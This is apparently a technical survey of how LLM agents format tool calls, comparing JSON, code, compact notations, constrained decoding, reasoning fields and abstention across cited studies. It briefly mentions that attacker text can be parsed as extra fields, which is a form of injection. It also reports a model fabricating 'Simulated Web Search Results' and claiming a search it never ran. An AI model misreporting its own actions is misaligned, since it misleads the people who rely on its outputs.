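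Reading TOON had mixed effects. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy fell from 89% to 53% on part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the benchmark Verma used, but rose 13 points on another benchmark. Writing was harder, and when a request required several calls at once, accuracy fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. The paper attributes this to the models having seen tool calls mainly in JSON during training. In pilot runs, models went back to JSON when the prompt asked for TOON inside a labelled field.

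The token savings were also unreliable. If the parser can't read a call, the agent has to try again, and each extra attempt adds more text than the compact notation saved. Qwen3-32B used 8% to 11% more tokens than with JSON in three of its four combinations of notation and reasoning mode. *Notation Matters* also cites earlier work on a security problem with TOON. Because TOON lacks explicit delimiters, a parser can read text supplied by an attacker as additional fields.

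An older experiment also suggests that models do better in formats they are familiar with. Wang and colleagues, who introduced code actions as CodeAct in 2024, first tested 17 models on single calls, so that code couldn't benefit from loops or stored results. The models wrote each call as a Python function call, a JSON object or a line of text in a fixed pattern. Llama 2 13B was correct 38.1% of the time in code and 37.3% in text, but only 8.5% in JSON. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 did best in JSON, at 82.7%, compared with 76.7% in code. Wang and colleagues suspect that companies had trained their closed models specifically on JSON, while the training data for open models included plenty of code but few JSON tool calls. Developers now train many open models on tool calls, so the Llama 2 figures are a poor guide to current ones.

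Sigdel and Baral studied how best to describe tools to the model. They wrote one master definition of each tool and generated three versions from it: a prose description, a JSON Schema, and a schema with detailed error messages about invalid fields. All three contained the same rules, which avoids a common flaw in such comparisons, where the schema gives the model more information. The model had to write its calls in the same format each time, so the study compared documentation rather than action formats.

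The model made an average of 5.39 invalid calls per run with prose documentation and 3.72 with either version of the schema. But valid, unhelpful calls rose from an average of 0.93 with prose to 3.03 with the schema. Part of that rise is automatic, because only valid calls could count as unhelpful. The step limit averaged seven per run, so the model wasted nearly all its steps with either kind of documentation. The detailed error messages made no difference to any of these averages.

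The agent completed no task in any of the 276 runs, so the pilot can't show whether schemas help an agent finish its work. The pilot also covered only eight tasks and one local model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Sigdel and Baral ran each combination with three random seeds, but the software was set to produce the same output for the same input, so the repeats probably add little information.

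### JSON and code on the same requests

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common test of tool calls. The scorer compares syntax trees, which represent the parts of a call, so it can cover thousands of functions without running them. The benchmark also includes requests that no available tool can meet and tasks that take several steps. The models Patil and colleagues tested did well on single-turn calls but had difficulty with memory and long tasks.

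*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* compares JSON with code in 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 309 items from the fourth version of BFCL. In the code condition, each tool became a Python function with declared argument types. The model wrote a script that called these functions and sent it as a text argument to a tool named `execute`. Because the code arrived inside a JSON tool call, the experiment actually compares one call containing a program with separate calls to each tool.

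All 309 items come from eight single-turn categories. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists 5,106 items, including 1,124 where the model should not call a tool and 800 that take several turns. The comparison leaves out both groups. Its scorer ignores punctuation and capital letters, so an email address with a missing dot could still count as correct.

Ten of the 14 models scored higher with code than with JSON, and one scored the same. The largest gains were 10.6 points, for GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra. But the average over all 14 models was higher for JSON (78.6%) than for code (77.0%), because the other three models did much worse with code.

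| Model | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Average of the other 11 | 78.0% | 82.3% |

The three models made the same unusual mistake of writing a backslash followed by the letter n where a script needed a line break. This is the correct way to represent a line break inside a JSON string, and the software converts it before running the script. But if the model adds an extra backslash, the two characters stay in the script and Python reports a syntax error. The paper doesn't establish the cause, but an extra backslash could explain the mistake. The prompt explicitly asked for real line breaks, and GPT-5-nano, an older and smaller model than GPT-5.4-mini, followed that instruction.

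GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini can write tool calls in code, and got every item right in a separate test with up to 48 calls per script. The published example from that test passes the program straight to a Python tool, while the example from the main test wraps it in a shell command, which adds another layer of quotation marks. The main test also ended after the first script, whereas an ordinary agent would have received the error message and could have tried again.

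The advantage for the other 11 models is less certain than it looks from the count of wins. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly four to five points in either direction. Among the ten wins, the intervals for JSON and code overlap for all but GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra. Comparing the two formats item by item would detect smaller differences, but the paper gives only separate intervals. If each model's result were an independent coin toss, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would occur about 9% of the time.

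The results for individual categories are even less reliable. JSON led by 14.1 points on requests that required several calls at once, largely because of the line-break fault, and code led by about ten points on user-contributed requests with several tools to choose from. But the paper reports identical figures for two pairs of categories, and one of these categories has 24 items, although EvalScope lists only 16 in the full benchmark.

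### Combining many calls

Code should be most useful when one call depends on another or when the agent has to repeat a call many times. In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote 82 such tasks, such as planning a trip with tools for flights and hotels, and allowed full Python programs in the code format. Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in 12 of the 17 models. The GPT-4 version that had done best with JSON on single calls solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed fewer turns with code, 5.5 on average against more than 7.5 with the other formats.

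The reversal within one model suggests that the ability to combine calls, rather than Python notation, made the difference. Some of the gap may come from the test's limit of ten turns, since only code could make several calls in one turn. An agent that had to look up 12 prices would run out of turns in JSON but could look them all up with a single loop in Python. Native tool calling now often allows several JSON calls per turn, which narrows that gap, although JSON still can't express "if the first flight is full, try the next one" in a single action. We can learn little from the weaker open models, because none of them solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

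*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* includes a 52-item test of sequential calls, in chains of 2 to 20. Six models did better with code than with JSON, seven did worse and one tied. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 80.8% with JSON to 96.2% with code, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1%, and GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% to 40.4% because of the line-break fault. The paper reports that code scored 18.8 points higher on chains of at least 12 calls, but only ten items have chains of 13 or more. With only 52 items in the test, the margin of error on a single model's score can reach 12 points either way.

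The tools in this test were also stand-ins that returned their own arguments instead of a result. In one item, the model has to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then the perimeter of a square with that side length. In the published solution, the model calls the circumference tool but ignores the output, works out $2\pi \times 7$ in Python and passes the answer to the second tool. This wouldn't work if the mail assistant had to look up Anya's address before writing to her, because the model can't calculate an address. The test therefore omits the main reason to chain real tools, which is to use information the model doesn't have. Code was faster in the test for 13 of the 14 models, often taking about half the time, because a script needs only one model call where JSON needs one for each step in the chain.

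The evidence is clearer for large numbers of independent calls. On tasks that required 7 to 48 calls, ten models were perfect in both formats, while GPT-5 made all the required calls on 71.9% of items with JSON and 96.9% with code. In further tests, Claude Sonnet 5 with JSON was perfect up to 70 calls, made all the calls on 75% of items at 72, and never made them all at 100. With code, it was still perfect at 100. GPT-5.6-Sol managed 100 calls with JSON, so the limit comes from particular models or their software, not from JSON in general.

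A loop in code also takes less text than a long list of JSON calls. The two formats used about the same number of tokens at 26 calls. With fewer calls, code used more tokens because its instructions take up more of the prompt. At 48 calls, JSON used 5,097 tokens and code used 3,535.

The paper also describes code as more robust when the prompt contains many irrelevant tools. When the number of tool descriptions increased to 128, average accuracy fell by 2.3 points with JSON and rose by 5.5 with code. But code started lower, and JSON's average across the published scores was still higher with 128 descriptions, at 81.3% compared with 78.1% for code. It is also hard to see why irrelevant tools would improve accuracy. Chance is a plausible explanation, since each condition had only 31 items, and so is the line-break fault.

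### Agents that write software

Coding agents usually have both kinds of interface, with typed tools for reading and editing files and a command line where they can run anything. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three sets of tools: a single code-running tool, the agent's usual tools, and a command line without editing tools. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 each attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 repairs to existing software, three times with each set. Since the agents could run code in every condition, the study measures the value of the additional typed tools, not the value of running code.

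Success rates differed by less than three points in every comparison, but costs differed more. The table compares the code-only setup with the cheaper of the two alternatives.

| Task | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 24.6% cheaper | 6.7% cheaper, within noise |
| Repairing software | 14.4% more expensive, within noise | 19.9% cheaper |

Claude Code wrote a Python script for each edit instead of a short editing command, and produced 40% more output on the repair tasks. Most of the extra output came from tasks where at least one setup failed. On the tasks that all three setups solved, it wrote only 4.1% more. Codex combined several operations in one script and trimmed the results before reading them, which saved input tokens. Codex's restriction was weaker because Yang and colleagues could only tell it in the prompt not to use its editing tool, but it broke that rule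 in fewer than 1% of recorded tool calls.

These results may not last. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which specialised code-editing tools raised the success rate by 10.7 percentage points over a plain command line. A later agent with only a command line solved more than 74% of the tasks in a similar benchmark.

### Matching the format to the task

The choice of format also depends on how easily a gate can check the agent's actions, as well as on accuracy and cost. Code is harder to check, and for a dangerous tool that can outweigh a few points of accuracy. An agent can use more than one format. The mail assistant could sort forty newsletters with a script that has access only to `archive_mail`, and use separate JSON calls for `send_mail` and `delete_account`.

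The recommendations below follow from the experiments above. None of those experiments tested all the formats on the same real tools, so developers should still try the leading candidates on their own model and tools.

| Task | Format to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a few tools without arguments | A yes-or-no decision for every tool, in prose or as JSON fields | Johnson and colleagues found a gain of 18.4 points and Somma and colleagues 14.9, with reversals in some models; the JSON version is untested |
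| One call or a few calls with arguments | Native JSON calls | *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* found similar averages, 78.6% for JSON and 77.0% for code; most models did slightly better with code, but three lost 20 to 27 points |
| Dozens of similar, independent calls | Code | Claude Sonnet 5 omitted JSON calls above 70 but completed 100 in code; code used fewer tokens above about 26 calls |
| Several tools with loops, conditions or results to pass on | Code, if the model writes it reliably | Wang and colleagues found a gain of about 20 points for the strongest model; the chaining test in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* was mixed and used stand-in tools |
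| Computing a result from files or data | Code | Yang and colleagues found equal success and a 24.6% lower cost for Claude Code, with no clear difference for Codex CLI |
| Editing existing software | Depends on the agent | Yang and colleagues found code alone 19.9% cheaper for Codex CLI, but possibly more expensive for Claude Code |
| Reducing the tokens spent on tool descriptions | A compact notation for input only, with calls still in JSON | *Notation Matters* found savings of up to 27% on input, but near-total failure when most models wrote several calls at once in a new notation |

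## Letting the model reason before the call

A model chooses each token based on the text already in its context, so written reasoning can help with a call only if it comes first. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to remind whoever hasn't answered a dinner invitation. The first argument of `send_mail` is `to`, so if the assistant starts its reply with the call, it has to name the recipient before it has written down who answered. Going through the thread in prose first lets it identify who hasn't answered before it fills in `to`.

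Chain-of-thought reasoning is the working a model writes out before it gives an answer or calls a tool. An action format can leave room for this reasoning, shorten it or rule it out. Studies differ on how much a shorter or missing chain of thought lowers accuracy, and on whether the prompt or the decoder is responsible. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and logic puzzles, which are easy to score but usually need more reasoning than a tool call does.

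### Early results and a dispute about prompts

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three kinds of reasoning task: grade-school mathematics, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. Accuracy tended to fall as the required format became stricter, and it was usually lowest in JSON mode. But on classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode often matched or beat prose.

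Some of the losses had simple causes. In the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode reply, so the reasoning came too late to help. Claude 3 Haiku's score on the mathematics problems fell from 86.5% in prose to 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. But about 60% of its JSON replies failed to parse, so much of that fall was probably due to broken JSON rather than bad arithmetic.

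In *Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal from the structured-generation company .txt, Kurt objected that the prompts didn't match. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, describing a schema or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts, and structured output scored one to four points higher than unstructured. The company has a commercial interest in that result, and the differences are small. On the 150-question last-letter test, four points is six answers.

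The complaint about prompts is still fair. With enforced JSON, the same model scored 77% on the last-letter task in Kurt's test but 2% in *Constrained Decoding*. Both schemas had a field for reasoning, but only Kurt's prompt included a worked example. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with an enforced schema, and its scores stayed within three points of its prose scores on all three tasks.

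### The cost of asking and the cost of enforcing

Lee and colleagues call the accuracy lost to a format requirement the format tax. To find its source, they compared replies to a prompt with no format request, a prompt that asked for a format, and the second prompt with a mask added to enforce the format. The difference between the first two shows how much accuracy is lost by asking for a format, and the difference between the last two shows how much is lost by enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models and four commercial ones on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Every schema had a reasoning field before the answer, and a correct answer counted even if the format was invalid.

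For the open models, asking for structured output lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. The models had room to reason but tended to use less of it. In 71% of cases the structured reply was shorter than the free reply to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers that were right in free prose most often became wrong when the reply got much shorter or much longer.

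Three of the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost almost nothing when the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it, and on average did slightly better. GPT-5.4-nano also did well with enforced JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points with enforced XML because it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON.

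Verma found the opposite pattern in the same kind of comparison on 200 grade-school math problems, using five random seeds and with the models' built-in thinking modes switched off.

| Model | Free prose | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of asking | Cost of enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | −4.2 points | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | −5.7 points | 4.4 points |
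| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 3.4 points | 25.3 points |

A negative value means the score improved. Verma describes the enforced result for gpt-oss-20b as noisy. In an earlier run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free prose because its thinking mode was on and its long reasoning hit the token limit before it reached an answer. That run would have made the format request appear to have a large effect when it had none.

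Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. On Lee and colleagues' competition mathematics problems, with examples and the schema in the prompt, asking for JSON lowered its score by 11.5 points and enforcing the format lowered it by another 5.2. Harder problems need more working, so shortening the working probably lowers a model's score more on them. That could explain why asking for JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score in only one of the studies, but it can't explain why Llama lost 25 points on easy problems.

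A schema without a reasoning field might explain why enforcing JSON lowers accuracy much more than asking for it. A model that is only asked for JSON can still work through the problem in prose and put the JSON at the end, as an example in *Constrained Decoding* shows, but a mask prevents this. Verma kept the schema fixed, so the experiment can't test this explanation. *Constrained Decoding* offers some indirect support, reporting that the older Llama-3-8B scored 71.8% on grade-school mathematics with enforced JSON that included a reasoning field. The prompts also differed from Verma's, and possibly the masking engines did too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

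Other studies also suggest that no single figure describes how much structured output reduces performance. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have had no training in following instructions, but often hurt instruction-tuned ones on generation tasks. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, criticise earlier comparisons for weak controls. According to a later study by Fan, that paper's causal analysis found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Verma advises measuring accuracy with and without enforcement on the model that will be used.

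### When a mask cannot lower accuracy

The proof in *Constrained Decoding* concerns an answer that follows reasoning the model has already written. Let $R$ be the prompt and that reasoning, and let the correct answer consist of the tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_T$. At step $t$ along this answer, let $Z_t$ be the total probability the model gives to legal tokens. The mask divides the probability of each legal token by $Z_t$, so

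$$P_{\text{mask}}(s_1 \ldots s_T \mid R) = \frac{P(s_1 \ldots s_T \mid R)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \;\ge\; P(s_1 \ldots s_T \mid R)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than one.

For example, suppose the mail assistant has already worked out that Bo is the one who hasn't answered, and is about to fill in `to`. For simplicity, the opening quotation mark counts as one token and each address as another. The model gives the quotation mark a probability of 0.8 and text that would break the JSON 0.2. After the quotation mark, it gives Bo's address 0.9, Anya's address 0.05 and the bare name "Bo", which isn't in the list of allowed addresses, 0.05. The correct output has a probability of $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ without a mask and $0.72 / (0.8 \times 0.95) \approx 0.95$ with one.

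The proof assumes that the grammar allows the correct answer. If Bo's address is missing from the address book, the mask cuts its probability from 0.72 to zero, and the assistant writes to Anya every time.

A grammar can also exclude an answer because of how it is formatted. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, which a grammar for bare JSON forbids. *Constrained Decoding* counts a fenced answer as wrong, so excluding it doesn't break the premise. This strict scoring also makes enforcement look very effective. Enforcement raised Gemma-2-9B's score on grade-school mathematics from 0% to 86.7%, but only 0.2% of its unmasked replies had parsed. A more tolerant parser would probably have recovered many of the rest. Where a model already followed the format, enforcing it changed little or nothing. Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% on the last-letter task with or without enforcement, and reached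 79.6% only when the schema also required exactly four letters.

The proof also assumes that the reasoning stays the same. Suppose that, without a mask, the assistant reasons in prose nine times out of ten and then picks the right recipient 90% of the time. When it skips the reasoning, it is right 30% of the time. Overall accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$. If a mask requires every reply to begin with the call, accuracy drops to 0.30. The inequality still holds because the probability of a correct call with no reasoning before it rises from 0.03 to 0.30. But the mask removes the replies that began with reasoning, which contained most of the correct calls.

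A grammar that allows reasoning but restricts its form can raise or lower scores. *Constrained Decoding* tested this by forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally raised mathematics scores, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6 points.

### Forced function calls

Many interfaces let a developer force the model to answer with a function call. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 100 hard competition problems, using a function for submitting the answer. Accuracy was 60% when the model reasoned in free text and 10% when it had to call the function. The forced replies contained only the function's arguments, with no reasoning before them. When the call was optional, the model made it for only eight problems and scored 57%.

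The table shows Fan's results for other interfaces on the same problems, as percentages correct. A dash marks a combination without a reported result.

| Interface | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text only | 87 | 56 | 60 |
| Free text, then a tool call in the same reply | 88 | 57 | – |
| Free text in one round, tool call in the next | 86 | 51 | 59 |
| Free text, then JSON in the same reply | 84 | 59 | 55 |
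| JSON mode without a schema | – | 51 | 51 |
| Detailed JSON requested in the prompt | 53 | 40 | 34 |
| Forced function call | – | – | 10 |

The 10% figure comes from one older model, and most tool calls are easier than competition mathematics. On grade-school problems, asking for the same detailed JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than four points. Still, GPT-4o showed a similar drop on the competition problems, from 56% to 17%, when the prompt asked for JSON containing only the answer. Adding a reasoning field raised its accuracy to 59%.

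The detailed JSON request, which was 1,774 characters long and asked for fields such as known values, an approach and verified steps, hurt the models in different ways. Haiku hit the 2,048-token limit on 49% of its replies, and its average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0% when Fan raised the limit to 8,192. Lee and colleagues used that higher limit and simpler schemas, which probably explains why they found no format tax in the same model.

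GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, yet it averaged 34.3% with the detailed JSON and 53.7% with a prose prompt that asked for the same content. Fan argues that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields competes with reasoning for the model's limited capacity. The results fit that explanation, but no experiment examined the models' internals to test it.

Fan also argues that stronger models have spare capacity. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results support this less firmly than its averages suggest. It first scored 93% with the detailed JSON but got 60% and 63% in reruns, which Fan attributes to changes in the provider's service. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on another set of 133 competition problems, which could be due to chance.

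### Ways to leave room for reasoning

The simplest remedy is to let the model write text before an optional call, as in the second row of Fan's table, but the parser has to expect that text. *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) describes a model trained to write a reasoning block before every call. The model named the right function in 99.2% of 240 test cases, but strict validators rejected many of the replies because the reasoning came before the marker that opens the call.

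A developer who also wants enforcement can delay the mask until the reasoning is finished, but must decide what switches it on. If an opening brace does, a brace in the middle of the reasoning could start the mask too early. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids this by waiting until the model is about to end its reply, then requiring the formatted answer, which adds 5 to 20 tokens. In *Constrained Decoding*, the method beat enforced JSON with a reasoning field for eight of nine models on grade-school mathematics and tied for the ninth. The gains ranged from half a point to 12 points. An agent shouldn't use it after every reply, though, because the mask would demand a call even when the model should make none.

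In a two-pass design, the model first answers in free text, and a second model call converts the answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons and lowered it in two, while using roughly twice as many tokens. The second pass can be a forced call, since the reasoning is already in the context. GPT-4o-mini scored 59% in Fan's two-round version, close to its score in free text. However, the second pass can copy the answer incorrectly. *Constrained Decoding* includes a case where the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya" as its answer. A schema that required four letters produced the correct answer, "oyaa".

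Many models have a thinking mode that lets them reason in a separate scratchpad before replying. In Lee and colleagues' tests, switching it on significantly improved results in 43 of 72 comparisons but worsened them in 11. The improvement was most consistent in mathematics. On a writing test, formatting still lowered performance even with thinking on.

If the developer needs everything in a single call, the schema can include a reasoning field:

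```json
{
  "reasoning": "Anya and Chen have answered. Bo has not.",
  "to": "bo@example.com",
  "body": "Can you make it to dinner on Friday?"
}
```

*Think-Augmented Function Calling* (2026) proposes adding a reasoning field to every function, and reasoning about individual arguments when they depend on one another. The application removes the extra field before it runs the function. The field has to come before the arguments, but field order has no meaning in JSON, so it's worth checking the order in actual calls. A length limit on the field can also cut off useful reasoning. Even a well-placed field may not prevent every loss, since Lee and colleagues measured their losses with a reasoning field in every schema.

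*Brief Is Better* (2026) found that when a model had to choose among two to four functions, its accuracy didn't rise steadily with the length of its reasoning. Long reasoning could make the model less reliable at following the JSON format or lead it to call functions that didn't exist. Filing a newsletter probably needs no written reasoning, while finding the one person who hasn't answered might need two sentences.

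These designs also affect what a monitor can read. If the developer forces the call for the dinner reminder, the log contains Bo's address and the message but not why the assistant chose Bo. A reasoning field is logged with the call, but the application has to save free text or the output of the first of two passes separately. A monitor can read reasoning in a hidden scratchpad only if the provider makes it available.

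## Letting the model decline to call a tool

Some requests need no tool. If the user asks the mail assistant whether archived messages still show up in searches, it should answer without calling one. Researchers call this abstention, and models are unreliable at it even when nothing forces them to make a call. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant to a BFCL request, leading models still called one 19.8% of the time on average. The error rate for open models reached 37.5%. A schema can make the problem worse by removing the option to decline, or by leaving it in a form the model rarely uses.

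### How a list of tool names can force a call

Some agents pick a tool in a separate step, and a developer can restrict that step's output to an enum of tool names. If the enum contains only `archive_mail`, `delete_account` and `send_mail`, the model has to respond to a question about searching with one of those three calls. Settings that force the model to call a function have the same effect.

Adding `none` to the enum lets the model decline, but it may still decline less often than it would in free text. For simplicity, suppose each option below is a single token.

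| First token | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| `Yes`, the start of an answer in prose | 0.70 | 0 |
| `none` | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| `archive_mail` | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| `send_mail` | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The mask reduces how often the assistant correctly avoids calling a tool from 75% to 17%, because it blocks the prose answer and most of the remaining probability is on `archive_mail`. If the software always takes the most probable token, the assistant with the mask calls `archive_mail` every time.

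### Separating the stop from the enum

Lee and colleagues, who traced most of the format tax to the prompt, warned against extending that result to function calling. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested the excluded case. A grammar limits what the model can write and also determines when it stops, so a comparison between free text and an enum mixes two changes. Lee separated them by running the same prompt under three conditions:

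1. **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens.
2. **Stopped:** the model could write anything, but generation ended at the first line break.
3. **Enum:** the model had one line, and the decoder accepted only a tool name or `None`.

The prompt always told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied. The test used 200 user messages from MetaTool, a benchmark for tool selection. Each message appeared once with ten tools that included a suitable one and once with ten that didn't. Lee ran three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. In the Korean runs, the user's message was in Korean, but the tool names and instructions stayed in English. The test used five random seeds and made 36,000 requests in total.

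The first three columns of figures show the change in abstention accuracy, in percentage points. The last shows the total change in accuracy on requests that needed a tool.

| Model and language | Stopping at the first line | Adding the enum | Total, abstention | Total, tool selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
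| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

Abstention fell by 8.8 to 29.5 points in four of the six combinations, with confidence intervals that exclude zero, and didn't clearly improve in the other two. For the smallest model in Korean, the middle condition, stopping at the first line, lowered abstention by 20.0 points, and adding the enum raised it by 19.5. Comparing free text with the enum without that middle condition would have shown almost no change.

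Most of the enum's gains came from giving the scorer an answer it could read. Compared with the stopped condition, the enum turned 698 wrong answers into correct abstentions. In 545 of those cases the stopped model had written nothing the scorer could read as an answer, and in none had the scorer rejected a correct decision merely because of word order. The accuracy figures imply that the enum also turned about 1,180 of the stopped model's correct abstentions into wrong answers. These counts include repeated runs of the same messages, so there are far fewer distinct cases.

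The enum condition beat free text at tool selection in every combination, but the largest gains are misleading because the 4B model often named several tools in its free-text answers, which Lee scored as wrong. Stopping those answers at the first line accounts for 53.7 of the model's 59.6-point gain in English and 49.2 of its 62.7-point gain in Korean.

Whether the enum is worth using depends on how many requests need a tool. In Lee's test, half of them did, and overall accuracy rose by an average of 7.7 points. For the 1.7B model in English, though, accuracy fell by 26.5 points on requests that needed no tool and rose by 11.2 points on those that did, so the enum helps only if more than about 70% of requests need a tool. This threshold assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, and it is higher if an unwanted call could delete an account.

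The results didn't support Lee's prediction that the enum would turn more abstentions into tool calls for Korean users, since a model reading Korean might put more probability on words outside an English list. For the two larger models, a correct abstention was more likely to become a tool call when the mask blocked more of the probability on the first token, but the smallest model showed no such pattern. Logging the blocked share may therefore help detect forced calls only in some models.

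The prompts also lacked the chat formatting that these models normally use. When Lee added it in a side test without the enum, the models wrote far fewer unreadable answers, so an enum would have fewer to repair. But they also put more probability on first tokens that the enum forbids, with a median of at least 99% for the two larger models. The side test doesn't show how an enum would affect abstention in an ordinary chat deployment.

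### Why the loss is consistent with the no-harm proof

These losses are consistent with the proof in *Constrained Decoding* that a mask cannot lower the chance of a correct answer the grammar allows, because the proof assumes exactly one correct string. In the mail example, the mask raises the probability of that string, `none`, from 0.05 to 0.17. The loss occurs because the grammar excludes the other correct reply. Lee's scorer likewise accepted many wordings, including any that said "None" without naming a tool first.

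The proof also holds the model's reasoning fixed, whereas Lee's free condition let the model explain itself. It concerns average accuracy when the software samples tokens at random, but Lee's software always took the most probable token. A rise in probability from 0.05 to 0.17 would therefore have made no difference as long as a tool name was still more probable.

Because decoding takes the most probable token, nearly all the broken abstentions must have begun with something other than the allowed token for `None`, even if only a space or a quotation mark. If the stopped model's reply had begun with the allowed token, that token would still have been the most probable one under the mask, and the abstention would have survived.

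### Mixed results in other small models

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) also compared free output with an enum that included `None`. It used RoTBench (a second tool-selection benchmark) and MetaTool's reliability test, where the right answer is always to decline. Each cell shows accuracy without the enum, then with it.

| Model | Tool selection (RoTBench) | Declining (MetaTool) |
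|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4% → 65.7% | 83.6% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% → 78.1% | 78.3% → 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2% → 62.9% | 43.6% → 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% → 64.8% | 53.5% → 66.2% |

Tool selection improved in all four models, largely because the enum eliminated format errors. Declining to call a tool got much less reliable in one model, stayed the same in another and improved in the two Llama models, which had declined least reliably without the enum. In an exploratory analysis of 16 models, Lee also found that the enum helped most with declining in the models that had done worst without it. Some of this pattern is automatic, because a model that already declines correctly 80% of the time can improve by at most 20 percentage points but can fall by up to 80.

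Tool names also affected accuracy at declining. Lee, Song and colleagues had each model suggest names for the tools from their descriptions, then renamed the tools to match its most consistent suggestions. With the enum on, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy at declining from 60.9% to 74.5%, still below the 83.6% it reached with the original names and no enum.

All the models in that table and in Lee's main experiment are open and have at most 8 billion parameters. Larger hosted models may behave differently, and none of these results gives a reliable estimate for them.

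### When an answer schema prevents every call

A schema can also prevent an agent from calling tools. Developers often want the agent's final answer in JSON so that other software can use it. If the mask for that answer is active from the first token, the agent may be unable to call any tools before answering.

Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed this in a working system that analysed trade inquiries. The model had to search the web for information about a buyer, then return a report in a fixed JSON format. They tested six open models with 20 to 397 billion parameters. Every model called a tool in every run when it had tools and no answer schema, but none did when the schema was added, so the problem isn't limited to small models. The main test used one prompt and only five runs per condition, but one of the models also made no calls in more than 200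 further queries.

Li and colleagues traced the cause in the serving program SGLang. The Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket, but a JSON answer has to start with a brace, so the mask blocks the tag and the model can only start answering. Setting tool use to "required" made no difference, and neither did reducing the schema to a few fields. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples also failed, because the mask acts after the model calculates its probabilities.

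The answers still fitted the schema, which made the failure easy to miss. Some models returned empty lists, and one filled the field for the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results". In some outputs, `need_search` was set to true even though the model had not searched.

GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model in the test, called its tools in every run with the answer schema on. OpenAI's service may apply the schema differently, but Li and colleagues couldn't inspect it. For the open models, they split the work into two passes. In the first, the model can call tools and has no answer schema. In the second, it has the tool results and the schema but no tools. This restored tool calls in every run and kept the JSON valid, but it required an extra model call.

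### Keeping both options open

Developers shouldn't force a tool call by default. Forcing one makes sense when it's already clear that a call is needed, for example because the user has pressed a button marked "Archive". In a conversation, the model should be able to reply in text.

If the developer wants enforcement, it should start only once the model has begun a call. *XGrammar-2* supports this by switching to the grammar for a tool call when the model writes the tag that opens one. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) gives a grammar for a complete reply:

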